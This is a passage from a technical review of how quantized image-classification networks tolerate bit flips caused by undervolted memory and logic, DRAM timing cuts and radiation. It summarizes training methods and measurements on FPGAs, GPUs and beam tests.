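These results may not carry over directly to ordinary INT8 networks, because SimpleNet uses group normalization. A version with batch normalization and no weight limit had an error of 3.8% without flips and 52.5% at a BER of 0.5%, compared with 4.3% and 11.3% for group normalization. When batch normalization recalculated its statistics from the test images, the error at that BER fell to 9.6%, so the statistics saved during training evidently no longer fit a network with flipped bits. A finished INT8 network normally uses saved statistics, so it resembles the version with 52.5% error. Clipping that version's weights to ±0.1 still reduced its error to 8.3%.

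### Training with random bit flips

Stutz and colleagues also let the network practise on flipped bits. Each training step works as follows:

1. Clip the weights to the chosen limit and convert them to integers.
2. Run a batch of images through the network and calculate how each weight should change to reduce the loss.
3. Make a copy of the integers, flip each bit with probability p, and repeat the calculation on the same images.
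4. Add the two sets of changes and apply them to the original, unflipped weights, which the software keeps as real numbers.

Each training step uses a new random pattern of bit flips, so the network cannot adapt to particular flips. On CIFAR-10, the flips begin only once the loss has fallen below 1.75, because flips from the start can prevent the network from learning. Running every batch twice roughly doubles the computation.

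The table shows test error in percent for networks with separate limits for each layer, where "flips" means training at a BER of 1%.

| Weights | Training | No flips | BER 0.5% | BER 1% | BER 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Limits only | 4.96 | 6.21 | 7.04 | 8.14 |
| 8-bit | Limits and flips | 4.62 | 5.62 | 6.36 | 7.02 |
| 4-bit | Limits only | 4.63 | 6.15 | 7.34 | 8.70 |
| 4-bit | Limits and flips | 4.83 | 5.95 | 6.65 | 7.48 |

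Limiting the weights accounts for most of the improvement. At a bit error rate of 1%, the limit reduces the 8-bit network's error from 32.1% to 7.0%, and adding bit flips during training reduces it further to 6.4%. Training with bit flips but no weight limit worked slightly less well than the limit alone, and it increased the number of unusually large weights, which widens the quantization range.

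The rows with both limits and flips are a fairer test of precision than the earlier 4-bit result, because the training is the same. The 4-bit network has 0.2 to 0.5 points more error at every BER, including zero. Precision itself therefore makes little difference here, as the fixed-range argument predicts.

The loss in fault-free accuracy depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, the 8-bit network trained with limits and flips had 0.3 points more error than the network trained with neither. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, a limit of ±0.1 raised the fault-free error from 36.8% to 37.4%, and adding flips during training raised it to 42.3%.

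Flips in activations and input pixels are harder to train for. Training with activation flips alone reduced the error from 21.6% to 10.2% at an activation bit error rate of 0.5%, but raised the fault-free error from 5.0% to 5.4%. Training with flips in weights, inputs and activations together gave a fault-free error of 9.2%.

Flips in 32-bit values can disrupt training. In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, the software recalculated the scales as the network trained, and the very large errors from these flips made the scales unstable. The researchers therefore left these flips out of the training and assumed that hardware would protect the 32-bit values.

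### One known pattern or any pattern

Weak memory cells stay in the same places, so a manufacturer could map the bit flips on one chip and train a network for that exact pattern. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* shows that such a network can do worse when the pattern changes, even if the change only removes flips. A network trained on one fixed pattern, with 2.5% of the bits wrong, had an error of 7.9% on that pattern. Removing more than half of the flips, which left 1% of the bits wrong, raised the error to 14.1% because the network had learned to depend on the wrong values. A similar network with a weight limit had an error of 7.4% on its own pattern but 61.6% on other random patterns at the same BER.

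Networks trained with random bit flips also worked with error patterns measured on real chips, which were not used in training. This included the chip whose bit errors lined up along columns. On a chip with nearly independent bit errors, the network error rate was 6.1% when 0.86% of the bits were wrong.

If the fault pattern is permanent, knowing it lets a network tolerate much higher fault rates. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) handles stuck bits by giving each weight the nearest value that its faulty cells can hold. Suppose the bit with place value 2 always reads 1 and the weight should be 5. Storing 5 would produce 7, so the software stores 6 instead. Combined with a training penalty that accounts for the faults, this method let a 4-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet tolerate up to 20% stuck bits. That rate is not comparable with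 a random BER, because the method has to know where the faults are.

Training with random flips also gives some protection against chosen ones. With 320 chosen flips in SimpleNet, the worst error found was 91% after ordinary training, 61% after training with weights limited to ±0.05, and 34% when that training also included random flips at a BER of 2%. Training against worst-case weight changes may not protect against random flips. *NeuralFuse* (2023) tested a network trained this way, and it coped poorly with random bit errors.

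### Training for wider margins

Yayla and Kumar object that flipping bits during training takes too much computation, reduces accuracy at high error rates and becomes impractical for large networks. Their alternative changes only the loss. If s is the score of the correct class, t stands for each of the other scores and m is the required margin, the loss is

loss = −log( exp(s − m) / (exp(s − m) + Σ exp(t)) )

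Subtracting m makes the correct class look less certain than it is, so training keeps widening the gap even after the network classifies the input correctly. The method also squeezes all scores smoothly into a range from −100 to 100, which gives the margin a fixed scale, so a margin of 32 is 16% of the range.

At a bit error rate (BER) of 1%, this added 15.3 percentage points to the accuracy of a 4-bit network that classifies small pictures of clothing. The gains were smaller with 8-bit weights, and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the 8-bit network did not become very tolerant. Increasing the margin beyond its best setting often reduced fault-free accuracy without improving tolerance.

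The average margin grew about 20-fold on the clothing and house-number datasets but only threefold on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, where the networks also tolerated fewer flips. This supports the link between margins and tolerance, although margin size alone is not a reliable measure, because larger scores can also contain larger errors. The label-smoothing experiment also fits this link, since it relaxed the demand for a large margin and made the network more fragile.

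### Shrinking the range of a trained network

A method from 2026 starts with a finished network and trains it for another ten passes through the data. Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, estimate the damage from a flip in a weight's most significant bit (MSB) as

damage = |g| × 128 × S

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and S is the layer's scale. Training adds two penalties to the loss. A range penalty shrinks the largest 1% of weights in each layer, which reduces S, and a sensitivity penalty reduces g for the 1% of weights with the highest estimated damage.

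The result was checked by flipping real most significant bits (MSBs) one at a time in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the average increase in loss for the 100 most harmful weights found.

| Extra training | Accuracy without faults | Size of an MSB flip, relative to the original | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| Sensitivity penalty only | 94.5% | 0.99 | 0.030 |
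| Range penalty only | 95.1% | 0.51 | 0.012 |
| Both | 94.9% | 0.51 | 0.009 |

The range penalty provides most of the improvement in fault tolerance and doesn't reduce accuracy here. It narrows the range of the weights while leaving typical weights alone. The sensitivity penalty does little on its own. When Rahaman and Bhunia made it ten times stronger, the estimated number of sensitive weights fell by almost two-thirds, but actual bit flips did as much harm as before.

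Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the two penalties together reduced fault-free accuracy by at most 0.5 points. The extra training takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training for the same number of passes.

In the ResNet-18, four-fifths of the sensitive weights that remained were in the first convolution and the group of layers after it, which matches the evidence that early layers are fragile. The method did little for the first convolution, which kept 92% of its sensitive weights because it has few unusually large weights to reduce.

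There is less evidence for random flips than for chosen ones. Rahaman and Bhunia tested only one BER, 6%. They protected the most sensitive weights with error correction and flipped bits in all the others. With about 12% of the weights protected, accuracy was 88.3% for the ordinary network and 90.6% for the retrained one. With only 5.3% protected, the retrained network reached 94.1%, although more of its weights were exposed. The researchers note that results from one trial depend on which layers the errors hit, so the 2.3-point difference between the ordinary and retrained networks may be due to chance.

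### Adversarial training makes networks more fragile

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist images altered slightly to fool it, makes the network less tolerant of bit flips.

Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (*Mind the Scaling Factors*, 2022) ran INT8 networks on a real accelerator circuit with 64 multipliers, built in reconfigurable logic. They flipped one of the top three bits of a weight or activation as it entered a multiplier, at rates from one in 500 computations to one in ten. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 predictions that changed, averaged over all these settings.

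| Network and training | Accuracy without faults | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, ordinary | 92.0% | 29% |
| ResNet20, adversarial | 81.6% | 47% |
| ResNet20, adversarial with strong weight decay | 77.7% | 40% |
| ResNet56, ordinary | 92.9% | 22% |
| ResNet56, adversarial | 82.7% | 43% |
| ResNet56, adversarial with strong weight decay | 83.4% | 36% |

Fasfous and colleagues attribute the fragility to larger quantization scales. Adversarial training spreads out the values in the network, so some layers need scales up to seven times as large, and each flip then changes the represented value by more. To test this, they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, until the scales in the convolutional layers returned to ordinary levels.

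That closed only about a third of the gap in both networks. When only the weights had bit flips, strong weight decay made the results slightly worse. The researchers suspect the normalization parameters, which weight decay does not directly affect. Narrower margins are another likely cause, because adversarial training also reduced accuracy by about ten points.

In the same experiment, the deeper ResNet56 tolerated faults better than ResNet20, although it performs more computations and therefore received more flips. Bit flips changed 60% of the predictions of a ResNet20 without batch normalization, twice the share for the ordinary version. This does not contradict the SimpleNet results, which compare batch normalization with group normalization rather than with no normalization.

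Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, found the same weakness in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. When they set random weights to zero, the adversarially trained network began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary one. But setting floating-point weights to zero is much milder than flipping MSBs, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of bit flips in INT8 weights.

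### Pruning has a smaller effect

In experiments by Fasfous and colleagues, pruning about half of a network's computations had little effect on how often bit flips changed its predictions. The share of changed predictions went from 29% to 27% in ResNet20 and from 22% to 28% in ResNet56. The pruned networks did worst relative to the originals when faults could hit all 64 multipliers. Because flips occurred at a fixed rate per computation, a pruned network received only about half as many, so each flip must have done more damage on average.

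Dangarikar and Merkel found no clear effect of pruning either. When they set 40% of the remaining weights to zero, average accuracy was 70% for the unpruned network, 94% for the network with 40% of its weights pruned, and 72% for the one with 80% pruned. But accuracy varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points for the unpruned network, so the apparent advantage of moderate pruning is uncertain.

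Each flip does more damage after pruning, perhaps because it is more likely to hit a part of the network that affects the output. In the segmentation networks studied by Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, pruning removed many channels with large negative biases, where flips had done little harm.

Changing the activation function can offset some of the damage, at least in floating point. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports that flips in the top exponent bit caused an average error rate of 51% in a pruned network with ReLU but only 21% in one with a sigmoid, whose output stays between 0 and 1. An INT8 network already limits its activations, so changing the function would probably help it less.

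## Chips run below their rated voltage

Simulations and retraining experiments set the bit error rate (BER) directly. On real hardware, the BER depends on the supply voltage, clock speed and temperature, and it varies from chip to chip. Tests on undervolted chips show which errors occur in practice, whether they behave like random flips, and how much power the lower voltage saves.

### Why lower voltage saves power and causes errors

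A chip uses power to switch its circuits, and it also loses some through leakage, a small current that flows even when nothing switches. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the standard formula for the total:

P = αCV²f + IV

Here V is the supply voltage, f the clock frequency, I the leakage current, C the capacitance of the circuits and α the share of them that switch in each clock cycle. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% reduces switching power by 19%.

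A lower voltage also slows the circuits. The delay of a logic gate is proportional to V/(V − Vₜ)ᵃ, where V is the supply voltage, Vₜ is the threshold voltage and the exponent a is usually between 1 and 2. This is a fuller version of the formula used earlier for ageing transistors. With a threshold of 0.3 volts and an exponent of 1.5, lowering the supply from 0.85 to 0.57 volts roughly doubles the delay. Slowing the clock prevents the resulting timing errors, but the chip then does less work per second.

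In a large accelerator, even rare timing errors add up. If each of 65,536 multipliers makes an error in one cycle out of 100,000, at least one of them makes an error in about half of all cycles.

Static memory (SRAM) fails cell by cell, starting with the weakest cells. Stutz and colleagues explain that the number of failing cells rises exponentially as the voltage falls. A cell that fails at one voltage usually fails at every lower voltage too, so existing errors stay in place as new ones appear. Error locations differ between chips and between memory arrays on the same chip.

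### How much energy unreliable memory saves

Stutz and colleagues reproduce measurements from a 2019 study of 32 SRAM arrays made with 14-nanometre technology. They express voltage relative to Vmin, the lowest voltage at which the arrays had no errors. At a BER of 1%, each memory access used about 30% less energy than at Vmin. If energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, the supply voltage was then about 84% of Vmin. At 76% of Vmin, the BER can exceed 10%, according to *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026).

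Stutz and colleagues' plot starts at a BER of about one in a million. If the BER rises exponentially from there to 1% as the voltage falls from Vmin to 84% of Vmin, it grows tenfold with each drop of 4% of Vmin. On this rough estimate, a network that tolerates a BER of 0.01% could save about 15% of the memory's energy, and tolerating a BER a hundred times higher, 1%, would only double the saving to about 30%.

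The arrays hold 512 × 64 bits each, or about a million bits in total, which is too few to measure much lower error rates. At a BER of 10⁻⁷, an INT8 network the size of ResNet-50 would contain about 20 wrong bits, while the test arrays would probably contain none. So a voltage that causes no errors in a small test may still cause errors in a large network.

*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* combines the energy curve with simulated accuracy on CIFAR-10. It estimates that networks trained to tolerate flips can save about 20% of SRAM energy with 8-bit weights while losing less than 0.8 points of accuracy. With 4-bit weights, the saving is about 30% and the loss is less than 2 points. These savings apply only to the memory and are measured relative to operation at Vmin, so they exclude any savings from removing the guardband.

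The reported power saving can depend heavily on the starting voltage. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* cites a saving of 71.6% in dynamic power and 46.9% in static power for a 28-nanometre SRAM, also at a BER of 1%. Dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage and static power to the voltage itself, so both figures fit a supply at about 53% of the starting voltage. The starting voltage was therefore probably the rated voltage. If so, much of the saving comes from removing the guardband, which would not require the network to tolerate any errors.

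### Five networks on three boards

*An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs* (Salami, Onural and colleagues, 2020) contains the most complete measurements of INT8 image classifiers on undervolted hardware. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The researchers used three identical Xilinx ZCU102 boards with 16-nanometre chips rated at 850 millivolts (mV). Each board ran Xilinx's DPU, the kind of accelerator whose compiled files Gongye and Fei later corrupted bit by bit.

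| Network | Task | Classes | Layers | Size | Accuracy at 850 mV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6 | 8.7 MB | 86% |
| GoogleNet | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21 | 6.6 MB | 91% |
| AlexNet | Cats or dogs | 2 | 8 | 233.2 MB | 92.5% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 102.5 MB | 68.8% |
| Inception | ImageNet | 1,000 | 22 | 107.3 MB | 65.1% |

ResNet50 has about 25.5 million weights, so the sizes appear to count 32 bits per weight. The INT8 versions would be about a quarter as large.

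The chip's logic and its on-chip memory blocks have separate power supplies. At the rated voltage, the two together used an average of 12.59 watts, more than 99.9% of it in the logic. Salami and colleagues therefore concentrated on the logic supply, which feeds the multipliers, buffers and wiring. The weights and input images were stored in a separate DRAM chip, so the experiment mainly tested timing errors in circuits and provides little evidence about flips in stored weights.

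Averaged over the boards and networks, the chips behaved as follows:

| Logic voltage | Effect on accuracy | Gain in operations per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 850 to 570 mV | No loss | 2.6-fold by 570 mV |
| 570 to 540 mV | Loss grows rapidly, to the level of guessing | Up to another 43% |
| Below 540 mV | The chip stops responding | None |

The guardband was 280 mV, a third of the rated voltage, and removing it gave most of the gain without causing any wrong answers. The square law predicts a gain of only (850/570)², or about 2.2-fold. The rest may come from leakage current, which also tends to fall with voltage.

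The square law predicts a gain of 11% over the last 30 mV, but the measured gain was 43%. The difference may arise because failing circuits switch less often and so use less power, but the experiment did not test this.

The lowest error-free voltage varied by 31 mV among the three boards, and the crash voltage varied by 18 mV. The 31 mV difference is as large as the whole range between the first errors and a crash, so a voltage that is safe on the best board can cause serious errors on another board of the same model. Three boards are too few to show how far the weakest chips in a production run would differ from the average.

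### Clock speed and temperature

For each voltage below 570 mV, Salami and colleagues also searched in 25 MHz steps for the highest clock frequency that caused no loss of accuracy. Speed, power and operations per watt are relative to their values at 570 mV.

| Voltage | Highest safe clock | Speed | Power | Operations per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 570 mV | 333 MHz | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 565 mV | 300 MHz | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
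| 560 mV | 250 MHz | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 545 mV | 250 MHz | 0.83 | 0.74 | 1.12 |
| 540 mV | 200 MHz | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

Slowing the clock restored full accuracy even at 540 mV, where the chip was close to crashing at full speed. This is strong evidence that the errors were timing errors. The slower clock also reduced the extra gain in operations per watt from 43% to 25%.

Salami and colleagues conclude that 570 mV at full speed is still the most energy-efficient setting. However, they calculate operations per joule by multiplying operations per watt by the relative clock frequency, which counts the slower clock twice. Energy per operation, usually defined as power divided by speed, fell by 20% at 540 mV and 200 MHz, so the slower setting saves energy if the application allows more time for each answer.

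In tests with GoogleNet, a fan varied the chip's temperature from 34°C to 52°C. Below the lowest error-free voltage, GoogleNet was more accurate on warmer chips, because modern circuits at low voltage switch faster when warm. Warming the chip raised its power use by only 0.46% at 850 mV and 0.15% at 650 mV. The lowest error-free voltage hardly changed with temperature, though the 18-degree range is small compared with what a camera or car might be exposed to outdoors.

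### Did the largest networks fail first?

Salami and colleagues observe that networks with more parameters, such as ResNet50 and Inception, were more vulnerable below 570 mV. But AlexNet was the largest network, more than twice the size of either, and they do not name it among the vulnerable ones. Network size alone therefore cannot explain the ranking.

ResNet50 and Inception were also the only networks that had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and they had the lowest accuracy at the rated voltage. Both probably classify many images by a narrow margin. AlexNet only had to tell cats from dogs, and even a completely broken network gets half of those answers right, compared with 0.1% on ImageNet.

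The number of weights is also a poor measure of exposure to timing errors, because these errors occur when the chip calculates, not when it stores a number. AlexNet has more than twice as many weights as ResNet-50, but it needs only about 0.7 billion multiply-accumulates per image, compared with 3.9 billion for ResNet-50. If every calculation is equally likely to go wrong, ResNet-50 has over five times as many errors per image.

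The experiment cannot separate these causes, because no two networks differ in only one of them. One could measure how much the task matters by training AlexNet on ImageNet, or ResNet50 on cats and dogs, and comparing the retrained network with the original on the same boards.

### Why lower precision and pruning did not help

Salami and colleagues also tested versions of VGGNet with 4, 5, 6 and 7 bits. Networks with 3 bits or fewer already lost too much accuracy at the rated voltage. The lower-precision versions performed more operations per watt but lost more accuracy once the voltage dropped below the safe level. But in simulations of memory flips, lower precision often makes little difference or helps, especially when the quantization range narrows relative to typical weights.

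This is probably because timing errors occur in the circuits that add up the products, which do not shrink when the weights do. In *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026) simulated such errors gate by gate in a 2-nanometre accelerator with 24-bit accumulators. At 0.5 volts, almost all the errors were in the top seven bits of the accumulator. These bits settle last because a carry must pass through all the lower bits to reach them. When the simulation included large manufacturing differences between transistors, errors appeared as far down as the 12th bit.

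INT4 and INT8 calculations were almost equally likely to produce a wrong result. A sum of small numbers still uses the upper bits of the accumulator to show its sign. When the sum changes from positive to negative, all of those bits switch, however few bits the weights have.

The same accumulator error can also do more harm at lower precision. If 4-bit and 8-bit networks cover the same real ranges, each step of a 4-bit weight or activation is about 16 times as wide. One accumulator step then represents a real value about 256 times as large, so a flip at the same position changes the output about 256 times as much, until the output reaches its limit. A 4-bit weight has fewer bits that can flip in memory, but this doesn't protect the network from errors in the adder.

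This explanation combines a measurement on one chip with a simulation of another. Salami and colleagues did not record which bits were wrong on their boards. Coarser rounding may also have made the low-precision networks less tolerant of additional errors.

The pruned VGGNet also lost more accuracy at low voltage than the full one, and the chip crashed at 555 mV when running it, instead of 540 mV. The pruned network performs fewer operations, so it should receive fewer errors if the error rate per operation is the same. In that case, each error must do more harm. This agrees with the accelerator experiments by Fasfous and colleagues, in which pruned networks received about half as many flips but did not consistently benefit. Greater harm per error does not explain the higher crash voltage, because a crash is a failure of the chip rather than a loss of accuracy.

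### Checking a simulator against a fabricated chip

To validate Ares, Reagen and colleagues tested whether random flips are a good model of low-voltage memory. They ran the same network in the simulator and on an accelerator chip that can lower the voltage of its weight memory and count the resulting errors. The network had three fully connected layers of 256 neurons each and recognized handwritten digits.

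At each voltage, they ran the full test set on the chip and recorded the classification error and the BER. They then set Ares to the same BER, spread the flips evenly at random over the weights and ran the same test set. The simulated and measured classification errors differed by 12% on average. If this is a relative difference, a simulated classification error of 5% would typically be off by about 0.6 percentage points.

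The result supports using random flips to model errors in weights stored in low-voltage SRAM. However, it covers only one small network without convolutions, and the activations and arithmetic were free of errors. Errors on other chips can also be less random, as on the chip described earlier, where they lined up along columns.

### Main memory with lower voltage and shorter waits

Large networks store many of their weights and activations in DRAM. To read a row of cells, the chip connects them to amplifiers and waits for the amplifiers to turn the cells' tiny charges into clear zeros and ones. The standard wait is 12.5 nanoseconds. Lowering the voltage saves energy and shortening the wait saves time, but both cause errors in weak cells.

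*EDEN* reports errors measured in eight DRAM modules at lower voltage and with shorter waits between commands. The researchers used these measurements to build statistical models of the faults. Lower voltage mostly changed ones to zeros, while shorter waits mostly changed zeros to ones. The errors stayed in the same places for days, as long as the temperature stayed within 5°C of its value during the measurements.

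A small network, LeNet, was also tested with its data in a real DRAM module. Without special training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell quickly once the voltage or the wait dropped below its rated value. After retraining with simulated errors, it kept its accuracy when the supply was lowered by about 0.25 volts from 1.35 volts, or when the wait was shortened by 4.5 nanoseconds. In modules from three manufacturers, evenly spread random errors gave nearly the same accuracy as the real ones, which supports the simpler model for DRAM too.

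The test equipment was too slow for larger networks, so the researchers simulated them with the fault models. The table gives the highest BER at which retrained INT8 classifiers lost less than one point of accuracy, and the voltage cut that produces that rate in one of the modules. Network sizes are for the 32-bit versions.

| Network | Task | Size | Highest BER | Voltage cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
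| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 528 MB | 5% | 0.35 V |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 233 MB | 3% | 0.30 V |
| ResNet101 | CIFAR-10 | 163 MB | 4% | 0.30 V |
| DenseNet201 | ImageNet | 76 MB | 1.5% | 0.25 V |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 23 MB | 0.5% | 0.10 V |
| SqueezeNet1.1 | ImageNet | 5 MB | 0.5% | 0.10 V |

Here the larger networks tolerated more errors, the opposite of what Salami and colleagues concluded. VGG-16 tolerated ten times the BER of SqueezeNet1.1 on the same 1,000-class task, although it has about 110 times as many weights that can be hit. The two studies tested different kinds of fault. *EDEN* flips stored bits and retrains the network, and a large network has more spare weights to compensate for wrong ones. On the FPGA boards, the errors came from the logic, and the networks had not been trained to tolerate them. The two smallest networks in the table are also compact designs, which seem to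 tolerate flips poorly for other reasons.

The tolerable rates in *EDEN* are far higher than in other studies. Its 5% for VGG-16 is more than ten million times the no-loss threshold that Ares gave for VGG16. Retraining raised the tolerable rate only 5 to 10 times. *EDEN* also accepts a small loss of accuracy, replaces implausibly large values with zero and fits the quantization range to the weights, whereas Ares used a wide fixed range. These differences may not explain the whole gap. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, an ordinary 8-bit network on TinyImageNet lost more than 7 points at a BER of 0.001%. The rates in *EDEN* are therefore not a safe guide for INT8 networks that lack its training and corrections.

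Different parts of a network can also use memory at different voltages. In ResNet101, the most tolerant group of weights withstood a bit error rate of 13%, about three times the limit for the network as a whole. The first layers tolerated fewer errors than the middle ones, and weights usually tolerated more than activations.

*EDEN* estimates its energy savings by simulating complete systems. With an accuracy loss below one point, DRAM energy fell by an average of 21% with an ordinary processor, 37% with a graphics processor (GPU), and 31% and 32% with two accelerators. With no accuracy loss allowed, DRAM energy with the ordinary processor fell by 16%. Shorter waits for memory made that processor 8% faster on average. Most networks gained little speed because they spend little of their time waiting for memory.

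### Measurements on newer chips

The best measurements of INT8 image classifiers on undervolted hardware are about six years old. Salami and colleagues used 16-nanometre chips, the SRAM curve comes from 14-nanometre arrays, and *EDEN* tested older DRAM types (DDR3 and DDR4). Recent papers still build on these measurements. *VolTune* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust an FPGA's voltage while it runs, relies on Salami's group for the effects of undervolting. It also cites their finding that the error-correcting code (ECC) built into FPGA memory corrects more than 90% of undervolting faults.

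More recently, Omidi and colleagues tested another kind of classifier on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPU, lowering the voltage from 1.031 to 0.806 volts without changing the clock. Power fell by 38.8%, almost exactly what the square law predicts, and the trained network classified images about as accurately as before. The GPU used 32-bit floating-point numbers, not INT8. Errors were rare, so the researchers multiplied the same two arrays a billion times to observe them. Nearly all the flips were in the mantissa, with few in the exponent.

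The GPU result does not show that networks tolerate frequent timing errors. The researchers chose the lowest voltage at which the GPU remained stable, so it may have reached its stability limit before errors became common. Similarly, the FPGA boards crashed only 30 mV below the voltage at which accuracy first dropped.

*VeSGA* (2026) reports a test on another FPGA board, using a classifier that represents each input as a very long list of bits and decides by majority vote. Lowering the logic voltage from 0.85 to 0.65 volts, the lowest the board's regulator allowed, changed none of the results. This agrees with Salami and colleagues, who found no errors above about 0.57 volts. Errors appeared only when the researchers raised the clock frequency. At 230 MHz, one faulty processing element corrupted most of its results, yet accuracy stayed within its normal variation on five datasets. Faults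 in the circuits that control the computation were more serious and could make the system hang.

The evidence for newer accelerators comes from simulation. *GAVINA* (2025) describes a 12-nanometre design that lowers the voltage more for less significant bits, and estimates a 20% gain in efficiency on ResNet-18 with a negligible loss of accuracy. In the 2-nanometre simulation by Maras and colleagues, timing errors in a single multiply-accumulate unit reduced an unprotected ResNet-50 to 0% accuracy on ImageNet. They avoided this by training networks to keep their sums small and ignoring the accumulator's unreliable upper bits. Together with a separate clock speed for each layer, these measures reduced energy use by an average of 39% compared with running at the rated 0.7 volts, and the image classifiers lost at most one point of accuracy.

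The same simulation suggests that differences between transistors matter more as the voltage falls. At 0.5 volts, allowing for slow transistors reduced the accelerator's speed from 1.3 to 1.0 GHz, a loss of about a quarter. At 0.4 volts, it reduced the speed from 0.6 to 0.4 GHz, a loss of a third. Until someone repeats the FPGA experiment on chips of this generation, it remains uncertain whether they also have a 33% guardband or such a narrow range between the first errors and a crash.

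## Radiation beams, electromagnetic pulses and errors seen in the field

Undervolting causes errors in a chip's weak memory cells and slow circuits. Particles and electromagnetic pulses can disturb any part of the chip, including control circuits that a simulation of the network's arithmetic leaves out. At ground level, neutrons cause so few errors in one chip that researchers have to use a particle beam to produce them faster.

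### From a beam to a failure rate

In a beam test, a chip runs its normal program while particles pass through it. The flux is the number of particles that cross each square centimetre per second or hour, and the fluence is the total over the test. Dividing the number of errors by the fluence gives the cross-section, an area in square centimetres. A chip with a larger cross-section has more errors in the same beam.

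At sea level in New York, about 13 high-energy neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour. The expected number of failures in a billion hours (FIT) is therefore

FIT = cross-section × 13 × 10⁹

In *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023), Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues used a British beam delivering 5.6 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. One hour in that beam delivers as many neutrons as about 177,000 years at sea level.

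They measured a cross-section of 1.21 × 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per bit for the on-chip memory blocks of a 16-nanometre Xilinx chip. That is 126 FIT per megabyte, about a fifth of the rate that Tyagi and colleagues assumed for registers. The table converts this measurement into the average time between flips in 25 megabytes of weights, about the size of an INT8 ResNet-50. The last row instead uses the rate from *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026), one flip per million bits per day.

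| Location | Average time between flips |
|---|---|
| Sea level | 36 years |
| Airliner at 40,000 feet, with 500 times the flux | 27 days |
| Low Earth orbit | 7 minutes |

The orbital rate may be too high for newer chips, because it corresponds to a cross-section about eight times that of the Xilinx memory. But flips accumulate until the device rewrites its weights. At the orbital rate, the bit error rate (BER) reaches 10⁻⁶ after one day and 10⁻⁴ after 100 days. The unprotected ResNet-50 tested by Rahaman and colleagues began to lose accuracy at a BER of 2 × 10⁻⁷, which it would reach in about five hours.

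### Neutrons on an INT8 accelerator

The most detailed beam test of an INT8 classifier used Xilinx's DPU, the accelerator also used in the undervolting and file-corruption experiments. In *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2021), Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on the DPU in a neutron beam for about three hours. Their 2023 follow-up also counted crashes.

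| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | FIT at sea level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 2,964 | 49.5% | |
| Different scores, same class | 2,886 | 48.2% | 676 |
| Wrong class | 46 | 0.8% | 11 |
| Crash | 89 | 1.5% | 21 |

At 40,000 feet, a device would crash or misclassify an input about once every 87 months. If every change in the scores counts as a failure, the average time between failures falls to four months.

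The researchers estimate that each 1.7-second run received an average of 0.69 upsets, 0.55 in the memory blocks and 0.14 in the configuration memory. At that rate, about 4,100 upsets occurred during the runs. There were 46 wrong labels, or roughly one for every 90 upsets.

They consider the reconfigurable logic the most vulnerable part of the system. In an FPGA, configuration bits determine what each circuit does and how the wires connect, so a flip there changes the accelerator itself. Of the chip's 143 million configuration bits, 59 million could affect this design if they flipped.

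A configuration flip stays until the device restarts, so one upset can alter the scores in many consecutive runs. Restarting took 38 seconds, so restarting after each of the 2,886 runs with harmless score changes would alone have taken 30 hours. Many of those runs must therefore have followed one another without a restart, and probably far fewer than 2,886 separate faults caused them.

The processor's data caches had error-correcting code (ECC), and its instruction caches had a simpler parity check. The processor logged 390 cache upsets, and the first paper says these protections kept the operating system stable. The follow-up attributes the remaining errors and crashes to cache errors too large to correct or to flipped configuration bits. The accelerator's own memory blocks had no ECC.

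The researchers also switched off the circuit that repairs configuration memory, because it could have fixed 1,700 upsets per minute when only about eight occurred. A device in normal use could keep it on and have fewer configuration errors, but would still have upsets in the memory blocks, which made up 80% of all upsets in the experiment.

### Other FPGAs and chips meant for orbit

Lower precision can reduce radiation errors because a smaller circuit with fewer stored bits has fewer places where a particle can cause an error. A 2020 study by Libano and colleagues, as summarized by Breier and colleagues, compared 1-bit and 32-bit floating-point weights in a small digit classifier on an FPGA. The binary version had 39% fewer wrong outputs, but the share of those that changed the class was 12% higher. If the 12% is a relative increase, the binary network still gave about a third fewer wrong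 labels. Simulations at a fixed BER do not fully capture the benefit of a smaller circuit.

Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, exposed an FPGA board to protons while it ran ResNet-20 with 16-bit fixed-point numbers. The board repeatedly classified ten CIFAR-10 images in random order. A persistent fault appeared in one block of 100 runs. The first 61 answers were correct, and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten images showed a bird.

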